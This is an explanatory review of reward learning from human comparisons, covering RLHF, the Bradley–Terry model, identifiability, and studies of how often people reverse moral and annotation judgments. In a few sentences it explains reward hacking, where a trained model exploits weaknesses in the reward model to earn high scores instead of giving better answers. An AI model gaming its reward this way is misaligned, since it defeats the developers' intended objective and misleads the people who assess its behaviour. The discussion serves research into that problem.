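# Can a Reward Function Be Recovered from Inconsistent Human Judgments?

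## Reward functions, comparisons and kinds of inconsistency

AI developers often cannot write down exactly what they want a system to do, so they infer it from human judgments. People say which of two responses is better, an algorithm finds a scoring rule that accounts for their choices, and the developers train the system to score well under that rule. The method works best if a stable scoring rule underlies the choices, but people contradict themselves and one another. Researchers in machine learning, statistics and psychology study what such choices can establish about the values of the people who make them.

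Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her father that his cancer is terminal. The family wants to keep this from him, but he has begun to ask questions. Answer A advises her to tell him the truth and suggests how to begin. Answer B advises her to find out first how much he wants to know. An annotator, a person who supplies judgments for training an AI system, prefers A on Monday but prefers B when she sees the same pair on Friday. A learning system that must give each answer a number now has one judgment in favor of each. Equal numbers would fit, but so would a higher number for A if Friday's choice was a mistake, or for B if it was a considered second opinion. The annotator may also have no settled view, in which case it is unclear what the numbers would represent.

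### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or response, with higher numbers meaning better. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the true reward function, which expresses what the designer prefers and is unknown to the AI system, from a proxy that the system optimises because the true one is too complex to write out. Reward learning infers such a proxy from human behaviour. It can use an expert's demonstrations, but developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons, which are recorded judgments that one of two options is better.

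The practical reason, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), is that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct response that someone could write out as a model answer, and people often find it much easier to choose between two candidates. The paper's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for changes. The user preferred the second answer, and anyone who knew the facts would presumably prefer it on any day. No such fact settles the question about the father. It is a hard case, meaning that relevant considerations support different answers and people disagree or waver.

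Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good responses written by people. They then collect human comparisons of the model's responses and use them to train a second network, the reward model, to predict the reward people would give a response. This network is often a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its responses receive high predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

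In late 2026 the large developers use human comparisons alongside written principles. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for the later training of its Gemini models. Anthropic also trains Claude toward a constitution, a set of principles in ordinary language. In an early version of the technique, Anthropic had an AI system use the principles to choose the more harmless output, with no human data on harmlessness. The constitution it published in January 2026 gives reasons as well as rules, and Anthropic has Claude use it to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. So training can still involve comparisons when no human annotator makes them, and human judgment then enters earlier,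 when people write the principles.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as a target for training and evaluation, and adds that no single method teaches all the behaviour it covers. OpenAI also doesn't expect intelligence alone to settle what "helpful and safe" means, since models often face questions with no single morally correct answer that everyone accepts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reinforcement learning teaches the company's models to reason before they answer, and that this reasoning allows them to follow its written policies.

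### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal rewards, the chance of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% when it is higher by 2. The chance approaches 100% as the gap grows but never reaches it, so under this model a person will sometimes choose B even when A's reward is much higher.

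The gap r(A) − r(B) equals the log odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of not choosing it. A gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of choosing A. A gap of 2 gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, or an 88% chance. Each additional unit in the gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Reward gaps also add up. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over a third answer C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so A must lead C by 2. The model then predicts that annotators will choose A over C 88% of the time, before anyone has compared the two. This is a claim about how people choose, and the data may refute it.

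Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For the Monday and Friday choices alone, the best fit is a gap of zero. With more repetitions, the annotator's inconsistency would become informative, because the rate at which she contradicts herself determines the size of the gap. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept this reading in many cases. They write that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts shows a weak but quantifiable preference (in Bradley–Terry terms, a gap of about 1.1), and that training on it can be defensible. They object that models of this type do not distinguish such a person from someone with no preference, or from someone whose choices follow the order of the answers on the screen.

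### Identifiability and shortage of data

Two choices are very little evidence. An annotator who chooses A 90% of the time would still choose it exactly once in 18% of cases where she saw the same comparison twice. If she could judge the case afresh four hundred times and her choices split evenly, her chance of choosing A would lie within about five percentage points of 50%, and the reward gap within about 0.2 of zero. Shortage of data is a real problem, but spending more time and money on collecting judgments can reduce it.

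A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, apart from harmless changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the reward as only partially identifiable when several reward functions fit equally well even with infinite data. The simplest example is adding 10 to the reward of every answer. This leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, and therefore the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the old rewards from the new. The ambiguity is harmless for a system looking for the best answer, because the same answer still has the highest reward.

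Whether an ambiguity is harmless depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues formalize this with two functions. The function f takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate in the limit. The function g takes a reward function and returns whatever the developer wants from it, such as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions or responses). The data suffice for the developer's purpose if any two reward functions with the same value of f also have the same value of g. The question of whether choices can determine the reward is therefore incomplete until someone specifies g.

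Other ambiguities are more serious than an added constant. If an annotator keeps choosing the longer answer, ten thousand more comparisons of the same kind will measure that tendency very precisely, but they may still not show whether she values detail or mistakes length for quality.

### Five sources of inconsistency

Quite different processes could have produced the annotator's switch from A to B, and the labels alone do not reveal which one did.

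The rater may have clicked the wrong button, skimmed one answer at the end of a shift, or found the two answers so close that something trivial decided her choice. This is random error, variation with no consistent direction. Averaging many judgments reduces it, and the Bradley–Terry model fits it most naturally.

Systematic error is a departure from what the person values in a consistent direction, so it survives averaging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common forms in preference data, which are that longer answers look more helpful and that annotators prefer fluent but wrong answers. The wording of a question can have a similar effect. For example, people make different choices when the same facts are described as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". Systematic error produces contradictions only when the misleading feature varies. Suppose an annotator leans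 toward whichever answer she reads first. She contradicts herself if the screen shows A first on Monday and B first on Friday, but she is perfectly consistent if A always comes first, so her consistency is weak evidence that her choices reflect what she values.

A cycle needs at least three options. A third answer, C, might advise the daughter to let the doctor speak to her father. The annotator might prefer A to B because A is more forthright, B to C because B is more personal, and C to A because C puts less of a burden on the daughter. Even if the annotator made the same choices every time, no reward function would fit them, because no three numbers can satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

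The annotator may also have changed between Monday and Friday. She may have thought about the case and revised her opinion, or her standard may have shifted without her noticing, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls annotator drift. Either way, one reward function may fit her judgments on Monday and another her judgments on Friday, while the average of the two may fit neither. Reflection would be a reason to trust the later judgment over the earlier one, but fatigue would be a reason to do the opposite.

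Finally, the two choices might come from two people. Each would give the same answer again, but their pooled answers look identical to those of one annotator who wavers. The two people may value different things, or they may only have understood the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Repeating the question cannot show which explanation is right, because each person would answer consistently in either case. The distinction matters because a real difference in values may justify different behaviour for different users, whereas a difference in interpretation calls for better instructions.

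These sources can mix within a single dataset, and even within a single label. They also all assume that the annotator had a view for her answers to express or miss, and she may not have had one. Ghafouri and colleagues rank responses by how much they reveal about a person's values. Non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion but must click something, reveal the least, and genuine preferences reveal the most. Constructed preferences fall in between, because people assemble them on the spot from whatever considerations are salient. The annotator's preferences here may well be constructed, since she cares about both honesty and gentleness but was thinking mostly of honesty on Monday and gentleness on Friday. If so, an average of her answers would reflect how often each consideration came to mind, which is some evidence about her values but not a measurement of a number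 she had all along.

### What "recovered reliably" can mean

Researchers do not always mean the same thing by recovering a reward function. The most modest goal is to predict further choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state the goal of preference learning as predicting which response in a new pair is preferable, given a new context. A reward model can do well at this by reproducing the annotators' habits, including their errors, so if they favour longer responses, an accurate model will score longer responses higher.

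Ranking options correctly is, in principle, a different aim from predicting people's choices. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines ranking accuracy, the main metric for reward models, as the share of test cases in which the model scores the truly better response above all the worse ones. Developers cannot observe the true reward, so they use human preference labels instead. In practice, the metric therefore measures agreement with annotators, which is nearly the same as predicting their choices.

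A correct ranking does not guarantee correct reward values, and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) treats the two as separate properties. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and learned rewards of 0, 1 and 10, which preserve the order. A system that gives the worst or the best answer with equal chance averages 1 under the true rewards, the same as always giving the middle answer. Under the learned rewards it averages 5, so training would favour it over always giving the middle answer.

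A third aim is for the reward to produce the right behaviour when a system optimises it. Training searches for high-scoring responses and may find ones quite unlike anything annotators compared. A reward model can rank ordinary pairs well and still give a top score to some strange response, which the system then learns to produce. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Pukdee and colleagues treat it as separate from the question of what comparisons recover. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* rejects the common assumption that every deviation from the true reward does harm. Skalse and colleagues note that a learned reward is good enough for finding the best policy if it has the same best policies as the true one, so ranking two bad answers in the wrong order may do no harm.

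The most demanding aim is to match what the person would endorse on reflection, given time, relevant information and a look at her own contradictory answers. Ordinary comparisons do not record this. Ghafouri and colleagues give some signs of a genuine preference, such as stability over time, robustness to rewording and a connection with what the person does. These signs are useful evidence, but people can hold a prejudice for years, act on it, and give it up once they examine it.

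For the annotator in the example, a reward gap of zero between the two answers might predict her next choice about as well as any other number, and it would lead a system to treat the answers as interchangeable. If an hour's thought would have settled her firmly on asking the father what he wants to know, zero is the wrong number for the last of these aims.

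## How often people contradict their own judgments

When researchers ask the same people the same moral question twice, most answers stay the same, but a sizeable minority change within days. These changes are more common in cases where people also disagree with each other, which are the cases where a developer most needs to know what people value. AI training datasets rarely put the same question to the same person twice, so the most careful measurements come from studies in which people decide who should get a kidney.

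### Choosing between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed online participants two fictional patients at a time and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 such choices, and participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and reordered their features to make these pairs harder to recognise.

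Three of the six pairs were easy, and participants chose the same patient in them about 99% of the time. In the other three, each patient had real advantages over the other. In one, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited two years longer and would be able to work 30 hours a week, compared with 10 for A. Participants chose A 63% of the time.

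Response stability is the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer when shown the same pair repeatedly, so someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable. In the larger of two studies, which analyzed 52 people, response stability averaged 99.0–99.6% on the easy pairs and 85.8–87.9% on the hard ones. The smaller study described patients with four features instead of five, and its 19 participants were more stable on the hard pairs, at 90–95%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

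An average of 86% implies more contradiction than it seems to. Two answers to one case differ if the person gives the usual answer first and the unusual one second, or the reverse. If each answer is an independent draw, the chance of this is

2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24

or 24%. That holds for a person whose stability is exactly 86%. Stability varied a good deal between people (the standard deviation was about 14 points), and allowing for this brings the average down to about 20%. So if a developer had asked each participant about a hard pair once, roughly one in five would have given the opposite answer on another occasion. The measure also has a higher floor than its definition suggests. Stability cannot fall below 50%, but a person who tossed a coin for each of 20 presentations would average about 59%, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

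Wavering doesn't explain most of the disagreement between people, though. On the pair that split participants most evenly, 53% to 47%, individuals were still 86% stable. Most of them had a usual answer, and the even split arose mainly because their usual answers differed.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for the cause of the instability. Misclicks probably explain little, since participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice in a pop-up and went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either, since on the hard pairs people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one (on one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). The number of differences between the patients also explains little, because people were 99% stable on one easy pair whose patients differed on all five features.

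The closeness of the call did predict instability. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, which gave every patient a priority score. People wavered more when the two patients' scores were close, as the model predicts (across the hard pairs, the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). Under the model, 86% stability corresponds to a reward gap of 1.8, and 99% to 4.6. A person could therefore waver on hard cases and still have a fixed reward function.

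Boerstler and colleagues raise the related possibility that a participant is indifferent between two patients and picks either one without having changed any view, though they point out that the patients would care which one was picked. They also see a problem for anyone trying to learn from such choices, because close calls are the most informative about where a person draws the line, but a single answer is least dependable in those cases.

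### Response stability and model stability

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from an overlapping team, recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions about two days apart and analysed the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three. Each patient now had eight features. The researchers again repeated six pairs, this time showing each twice per session, and graded them by difficulty. In the easiest, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, while in the hardest, four features favoured each patient.

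Instability, which is 100% minus response stability, averaged between 6% and 20% depending on the pair, and was higher on the harder pairs. By the formula above, two answers to one case would differ roughly 11% to 32% of the time. An instability of 20% is high, since a person who answered by tossing a coin would show only 34–38% over six to ten presentations. People also changed their answers more if they weighed many features instead of a few, and slightly more if they took longer to decide, which suggests that inattention is not the whole explanation.

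Response stability covers only the six repeated pairs. To find out whether people also changed how they weighed the features, Keswani and colleagues measured what they call model stability. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, then had the models predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is the agreement between two sessions' models beyond what chance would produce:

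(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.6.

A participant can score high on one measure and low on the other. Someone who always weighs the features in the same way may still waver on close calls, which gives low response stability and high model stability. Someone else may decide after the second session that a criminal record shouldn't count. That person's model changes, but their answers to the six repeated pairs may stay the same if other features still favour the same patients. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups.

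| Group | People | How they decided across sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | Also narrowed to fewer features, from a broader start |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

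Dividing people into these groups at the median labels about half of them unstable, no matter how stable they are overall. Also, 60 choices give only a rough estimate of a person's model, so the models from two sessions will differ somewhat even if the person's preferences stay the same.

Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who applied one fixed rule every time, to check how much disagreement between sessions comes from fitting models to so few choices. Models of the same simulated participant agreed across sessions on about 88% of pairs, compared with about 80% for real participants. This suggests that more than half of the apparent disagreement between a real person's sessions comes from the model fitting. Models of two different participants agreed on 73–75% of pairs, only about six points less than models of the same participant from different sessions.

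People who were unstable on both measures were also the hardest to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry neural network on 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on everyone's choices together, the difference was smaller, at 5 percentage points, but its error rate was higher than the neural network's for every group.

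Part of that 0.16 is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer to a case 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time, even if it has captured the person's values perfectly. The higher error rate therefore doesn't show that the network learned the wrong weights.

The researchers also tested whether these people's judgments were merely noisy or were changing. They trained a network on one session and tracked its errors through the later ones. If the noise were steady, the error rate would stay flat. For the group that was unstable on both measures, the error rate rose significantly over time in three of four tests, and the rise in the fourth just missed statistical significance. So the judgments of some of these participants probably changed. The choices don't include anyone's reasons, so we can't tell from them whether the change was error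 or moral learning.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

Kidney allocation might be unusual, since the patients are described by lists of numbers and few people have thought about the question before. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) used a more familiar kind of case, the sacrificial dilemma, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The 288 participants judged six such dilemmas, then judged them again 6–8 days later with the characters' names changed. They answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle.

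Almost half of the ratings (49%) changed by at least a point within a week. In 14% of cases, the rating crossed the midpoint, reversing the person's verdict, and these reversals averaged more than half the scale. The reversal rate ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off "neither", so about a quarter of verdicts changed category. Over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts.

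The correlation between the two weeks' ratings was 0.66. Helzer and colleagues had earlier found the same correlation and interpreted it as high consistency. High consistency in this sense is compatible with the reversals, because a correlation mostly reflects whether people keep their places relative to one another. The reversal rate is more informative for reward learning, since a training label usually records which side of a cutoff a judgment falls on. Dilemmas are designed to put values in conflict, but judgments about them do not seem exceptionally unstable, as retests of other moral questionnaires have given correlations from 0.44 to 0.82.

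Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked whether people had reasons for changing their minds. They assumed that a reasoned change should last, so they brought back 241 participants for a third round. Participants who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely to reverse again, with odds about five times as high. Only 16% said that they had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas through thought or discussion, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. Scores on tests of reflective thinking predicted very little. The third round isn't conclusive, because someone still working through a dilemma might also change their verdict twice in two weeks. Together, though, these results make it unlikely that most of the changes were reasoned.

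All of these participants were lay people judging invented cases, but evidence from philosophy suggests that specialists may do no better. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers versions of the trolley problem in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as those of other academics, even among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue. A compulsory pause for reflection did not reduce the effect. The experiment compared groups who saw different orders, so it did not measure how often individual philosophers reverse their own judgments.

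Doctors have been retested directly, though on a medical question rather than a moral one. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (2016) report in *Noise* that when pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61. Neither result shows how transplant doctors would answer the kidney questions, since they would know much more about the patients' prospects and would be used to living with the consequences.

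### Repeated judgments of AI responses

Few studies retest the comparisons used to train AI systems, and those that do are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the user. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again.

When ten people judged a total of 75 pairs of answers a second time, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, so the margin of error is more than ten points either way. A switch to "about the same" apparently counts as a change too, which makes people look less consistent than a forced choice would. Taken at face value, though, 68% agreement corresponds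 to response stability of about 80%, which is as low as on the hardest kidney pairs. The researchers responded to the inconsistency by testing their reward model only on the "much better" judgments.

People's general statements about AI look steadier than their judgments of particular responses. The 1,500 participants in PRISM, the feedback dataset with the question about the South African president, each wrote a few sentences in 2023 about how they wanted AI systems to behave. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought 530 of them back two years later, and 92% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences. In the same experiment, participants talked with four AI models, then ranked them and rated them on a scale from 0 to 100. The highest-rated model also ranked first only 69% of the time, although people gave both judgments in one sitting.

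The two figures aren't strictly comparable. People easily agree with something they wrote themselves, and nearly half of the participants edited their statement when they had the chance. Ties in the ratings may explain some of the mismatches. People can also stand by a general statement for years because it is too vague to settle the cases they waver on.

### Answers without an underlying preference

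The evidence so far is compatible with each person having a preference and reporting it imperfectly. The non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe don't fit this explanation, because the person has no preference to report. Their evidence goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly from one interview to the next. Many respondents may have answered just to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

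Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating questions under varied conditions to distinguish absent, constructed and genuine preferences. If answers vary widely on content people have no reason to care about, the preference is probably absent. If answers change with the wording, the preference is probably constructed. A fourth category, measurement artifacts, covers cases such as a misread response.

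Each category calls for a different remedy. They recommend giving absent preferences little or no weight, asking better questions where preferences are constructed, and fixing the task where it produced an artifact.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined how common inconsistency is using two datasets in which the same annotator had scored matching or similar items. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 68,371 scored responses, many of them on controversial or value-laden topics. *PluriHarms* (2026) presents US-based annotators' ratings of how harmful English prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100.

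| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What annotators scored | Responses | Harmfulness of prompts |
| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

The 15-point threshold is a convention, close to one standard deviation of the score differences, and a different threshold would change the rates.

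The PluriHarms figure of 36% also includes differences that are not contradictions. No annotator saw the same prompt twice, so the figure comes from comparing ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts, and four of those pairs differ in substance. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, while the second asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. Annotators rated the second 23 points more harmful on average, which is sensible because the request is broader. When Ghafouri and colleagues counted only large differences between equivalent prompts and clear mistakes in ordering the others, the rate fell to 12%.

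In the PRISM column, 20% of pairs are inconsistent, but the median annotator's rate is 56%. The higher figure probably comes from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues used in a robustness check, where 55% were inconsistent. That rate hardly changed when they required the prompts to be more alike. The 20% figure is safer because the larger pool matches prompts and may include different responses that deserved different scores. PRISM participants scored up to four models' responses to their opening prompt.

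#### "Hello" and the reactor

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 inconsistent cases in which the annotator, prompt, response and model were all identical. They classified these by hand as 25 absent preferences, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, a person typed "Hello", the model replied with a greeting and an offer of help, and the person scored this same reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues could think of no preference that would explain these scores. One constructed preference involved a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one annotator scored 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind.

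PRISM's scoring method could also explain why the same response received different scores. According to Kirk and colleagues, participants scored rival responses together, so a greeting may have scored lower beside a warmer one than beside a broken one. After the opening turn, PRISM also showed two replies from a single model at once. If the two were identical, both scores may come from the same screen, and the difference would not be a change over time.

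The classification has limits, most of which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on the researchers' view of which preferences are plausible, and a person with no preference can behave just like one with a very unstable preference. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as absent preferences, but content type was one of the things they considered when classifying, so the pattern partly results from their method. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the 57% with absent preferences doesn't measure how common such answers are in PRISM as a whole.

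PluriHarms gives the clearest example of sensitivity to wording. One prompt asked for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. Another asked for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues consider these the same dangerous request, but one annotator rated the first 100 for harm and the second 0. Across the three pairs of prompts they judged equivalent, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

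The averages show more than one kind of error. On the reactor pair, 24% of annotators rated the two wordings more than 30 points apart, and the average rating was 15 points higher for the first wording. Adding annotators would not remove that shift, so it is a systematic error if the two requests are equivalent. On a pair of prompts about finding security flaws in an app, almost as many annotators (22%) gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only a point because the individual differences largely cancelled out, as random errors would.

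#### Whether inconsistency changes the majority's verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent annotators make harm labels more permissive as well as noisier. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated PluriHarms prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. Removing the high-inconsistency annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

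This result depends on a different measure of inconsistency, which does not use repeated answers. For each annotator, the researchers computed the variance of the ratings for all prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divided it by the variance of the same annotator's ratings for random sets of prompts. A high ratio means that the annotator's ratings vary widely within a theme.

But a wide spread may reflect good judgment. An annotator who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a serious invasion of privacy 90 has a higher ratio than one who rates both 90. The scale also stops at 100, so people who rate most prompts in a theme as very harmful have little room to vary. This limit alone would produce some association between low inconsistency and high harm ratings.

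In simulations with five annotators per prompt, 17 majority verdicts flipped when only the more consistent annotators were used, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent ones were. Some prompts are probably so close to the cutoff of 50 that almost any change of annotators would flip their verdicts. The simulations show that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but they do not show that the more consistent annotators' labels are closer to what people value.

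Nobody has yet shown that such filtering improves a reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question. They also found that age, politics, education and other traits of annotators predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not use these traits to recruit more consistent annotators. Measuring inconsistency directly would be fairly cheap. By their estimate, repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 annotations would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. The repeated items would identify annotators who answer almost at random, but developers could not tell from a low consistency score whether an annotator had no preference or was constructing one each time.

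## What comparisons reveal when errors are random

An annotator who sometimes errs can reveal more about her rewards than one who never does, provided that her errors are random. Suppose an annotator has a fixed reward for every answer and always chooses the answer with the higher one. If she prefers A to B and B to C, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit her choices, but so do 10, 1 and 0, or any other three numbers in the same order. Asking her again would not help, because she would make the same choices. Her choices reveal the order of the rewards but not the distances between them.

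A judge's ranking is enough if a system only has to pick the best of the answers she compared. It may not be enough when an action can have more than one outcome. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a choice between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0, and a gamble that is equally likely to end in a win or in a loss of 10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble averages +0.5 and is the better choice, but if the win is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and is the worse one. In both cases, an error-free judge who compares outcomes will rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss third, so her comparisons can't show whether to gamble, however many she makes.

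An order can reveal even less when the options have several features. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) consider a judge who multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the judge is choosing between kidney patients, and one patient in every pair has the advantage on every feature, the judge will always pick that patient, whatever the weights are. A learner could predict all further choices of this kind perfectly without knowing anything about the weights. Ge and colleagues use pairs like these to prove that even error-free choices may never reveal the weights if the learner can't decide which questions to ask. This is a worst case, since most real datasets include some pairs with trade-offs, and each of those rules out some weights.

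### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse and colleagues test whether data suffice for a purpose by sorting all possible reward functions into groups that would generate the same data. Even with unlimited data, a developer can identify only the group that contains the true reward. That is enough if every reward function in the group would serve the developer's purpose equally well. In the gambling example they would not, because wins of 9 and 11 generate the same comparisons but call for different actions.

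In chatbot data, annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt can be shifted by a different constant. A developer could add 5 to the reward of every answer about the dying father, subtract 3 from every answer about the South African president, and still predict exactly the same choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that comparisons identify even the differences in reward only for the range of options they cover.

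These constants matter if a developer wants to find the prompts that the system answers worst. The difference between a reward of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another may reflect only the constants, which come from how the network happened to generalise and not from anyone's choices.

Rescaling is a second ambiguity. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes neither the order of the options nor the best policy. A third, potential shaping, arises in tasks with many steps, such as finding the way out of a maze. A designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s, then adds

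γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that comes one step later. Along any path, the amount added for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it. Over a whole path, only −Φ(start) remains. All paths from the same starting point therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

Skalse and colleagues prove which aspects of a reward function unlimited comparisons would leave undetermined in tasks with a finite number of states. For noisy judgments, they assume that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the total reward of each piece of behaviour, and that the learner knows how noisy the judge is.

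| Unlimited comparisons | What they leave open |
| --- | --- |
| Noisy, between stretches of behaviour | Rewards for steps that cannot occur |
| Noisy, between whole paths | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, and rewards for steps that no path reaches |
| Error-free, between stretches of behaviour | Rescaling and rewards for impossible steps; in some tasks also other changes that keep the order of rewards and leave zero at zero |
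| Error-free, between whole paths | At least rescaling, plus everything that noisy comparisons of whole paths leave open |
| Error-free, between gambles over whole paths | Exactly rescaling, plus everything that noisy comparisons of whole paths leave open |

Noisy comparisons of stretches narrow down the reward function more than error-free ones do. They even determine the constant that could otherwise be added to the reward, because the judge may compare stretches of different lengths, including an empty one whose total reward is zero. Skalse and colleagues stress that these results depend heavily on the precise form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

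Both kinds of noisy comparison are sufficient for finding the best policy in a fixed environment, but error-free comparisons of outcomes sometimes are not. Choices between gambles supply the missing information, since accepting an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10 shows something about how much the person values the gain relative to the loss. Finding the best policy is harder in a new environment if the system can reach states there that it couldn't reach in training. The data do not constrain the rewards in those states, so the learned values will mostly reflect the tendencies of the learning algorithm.

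Sorting reward functions into groups shows whether an ambiguity could do harm, but not how much. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures the harm by the worst loss possible under any reward function consistent with the data. Suppose the developer in the gambling example knows only that the win is worth between 0 and 20. Most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward function that fits. A system using a value of 20 would always gamble, losing 5 per decision on average if the win were really worth nothing. A system that always played safe would forgo 5 per decision on average if the win were worth 20. Gambling half the time limits the worst average loss to 2.5 per decision.

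Lazzati and Metelli recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss, and use that loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the intended purpose. The developer still needs some limit on the possible rewards, and in this example that limit cannot come from the comparisons.

### Preference strength from error rates

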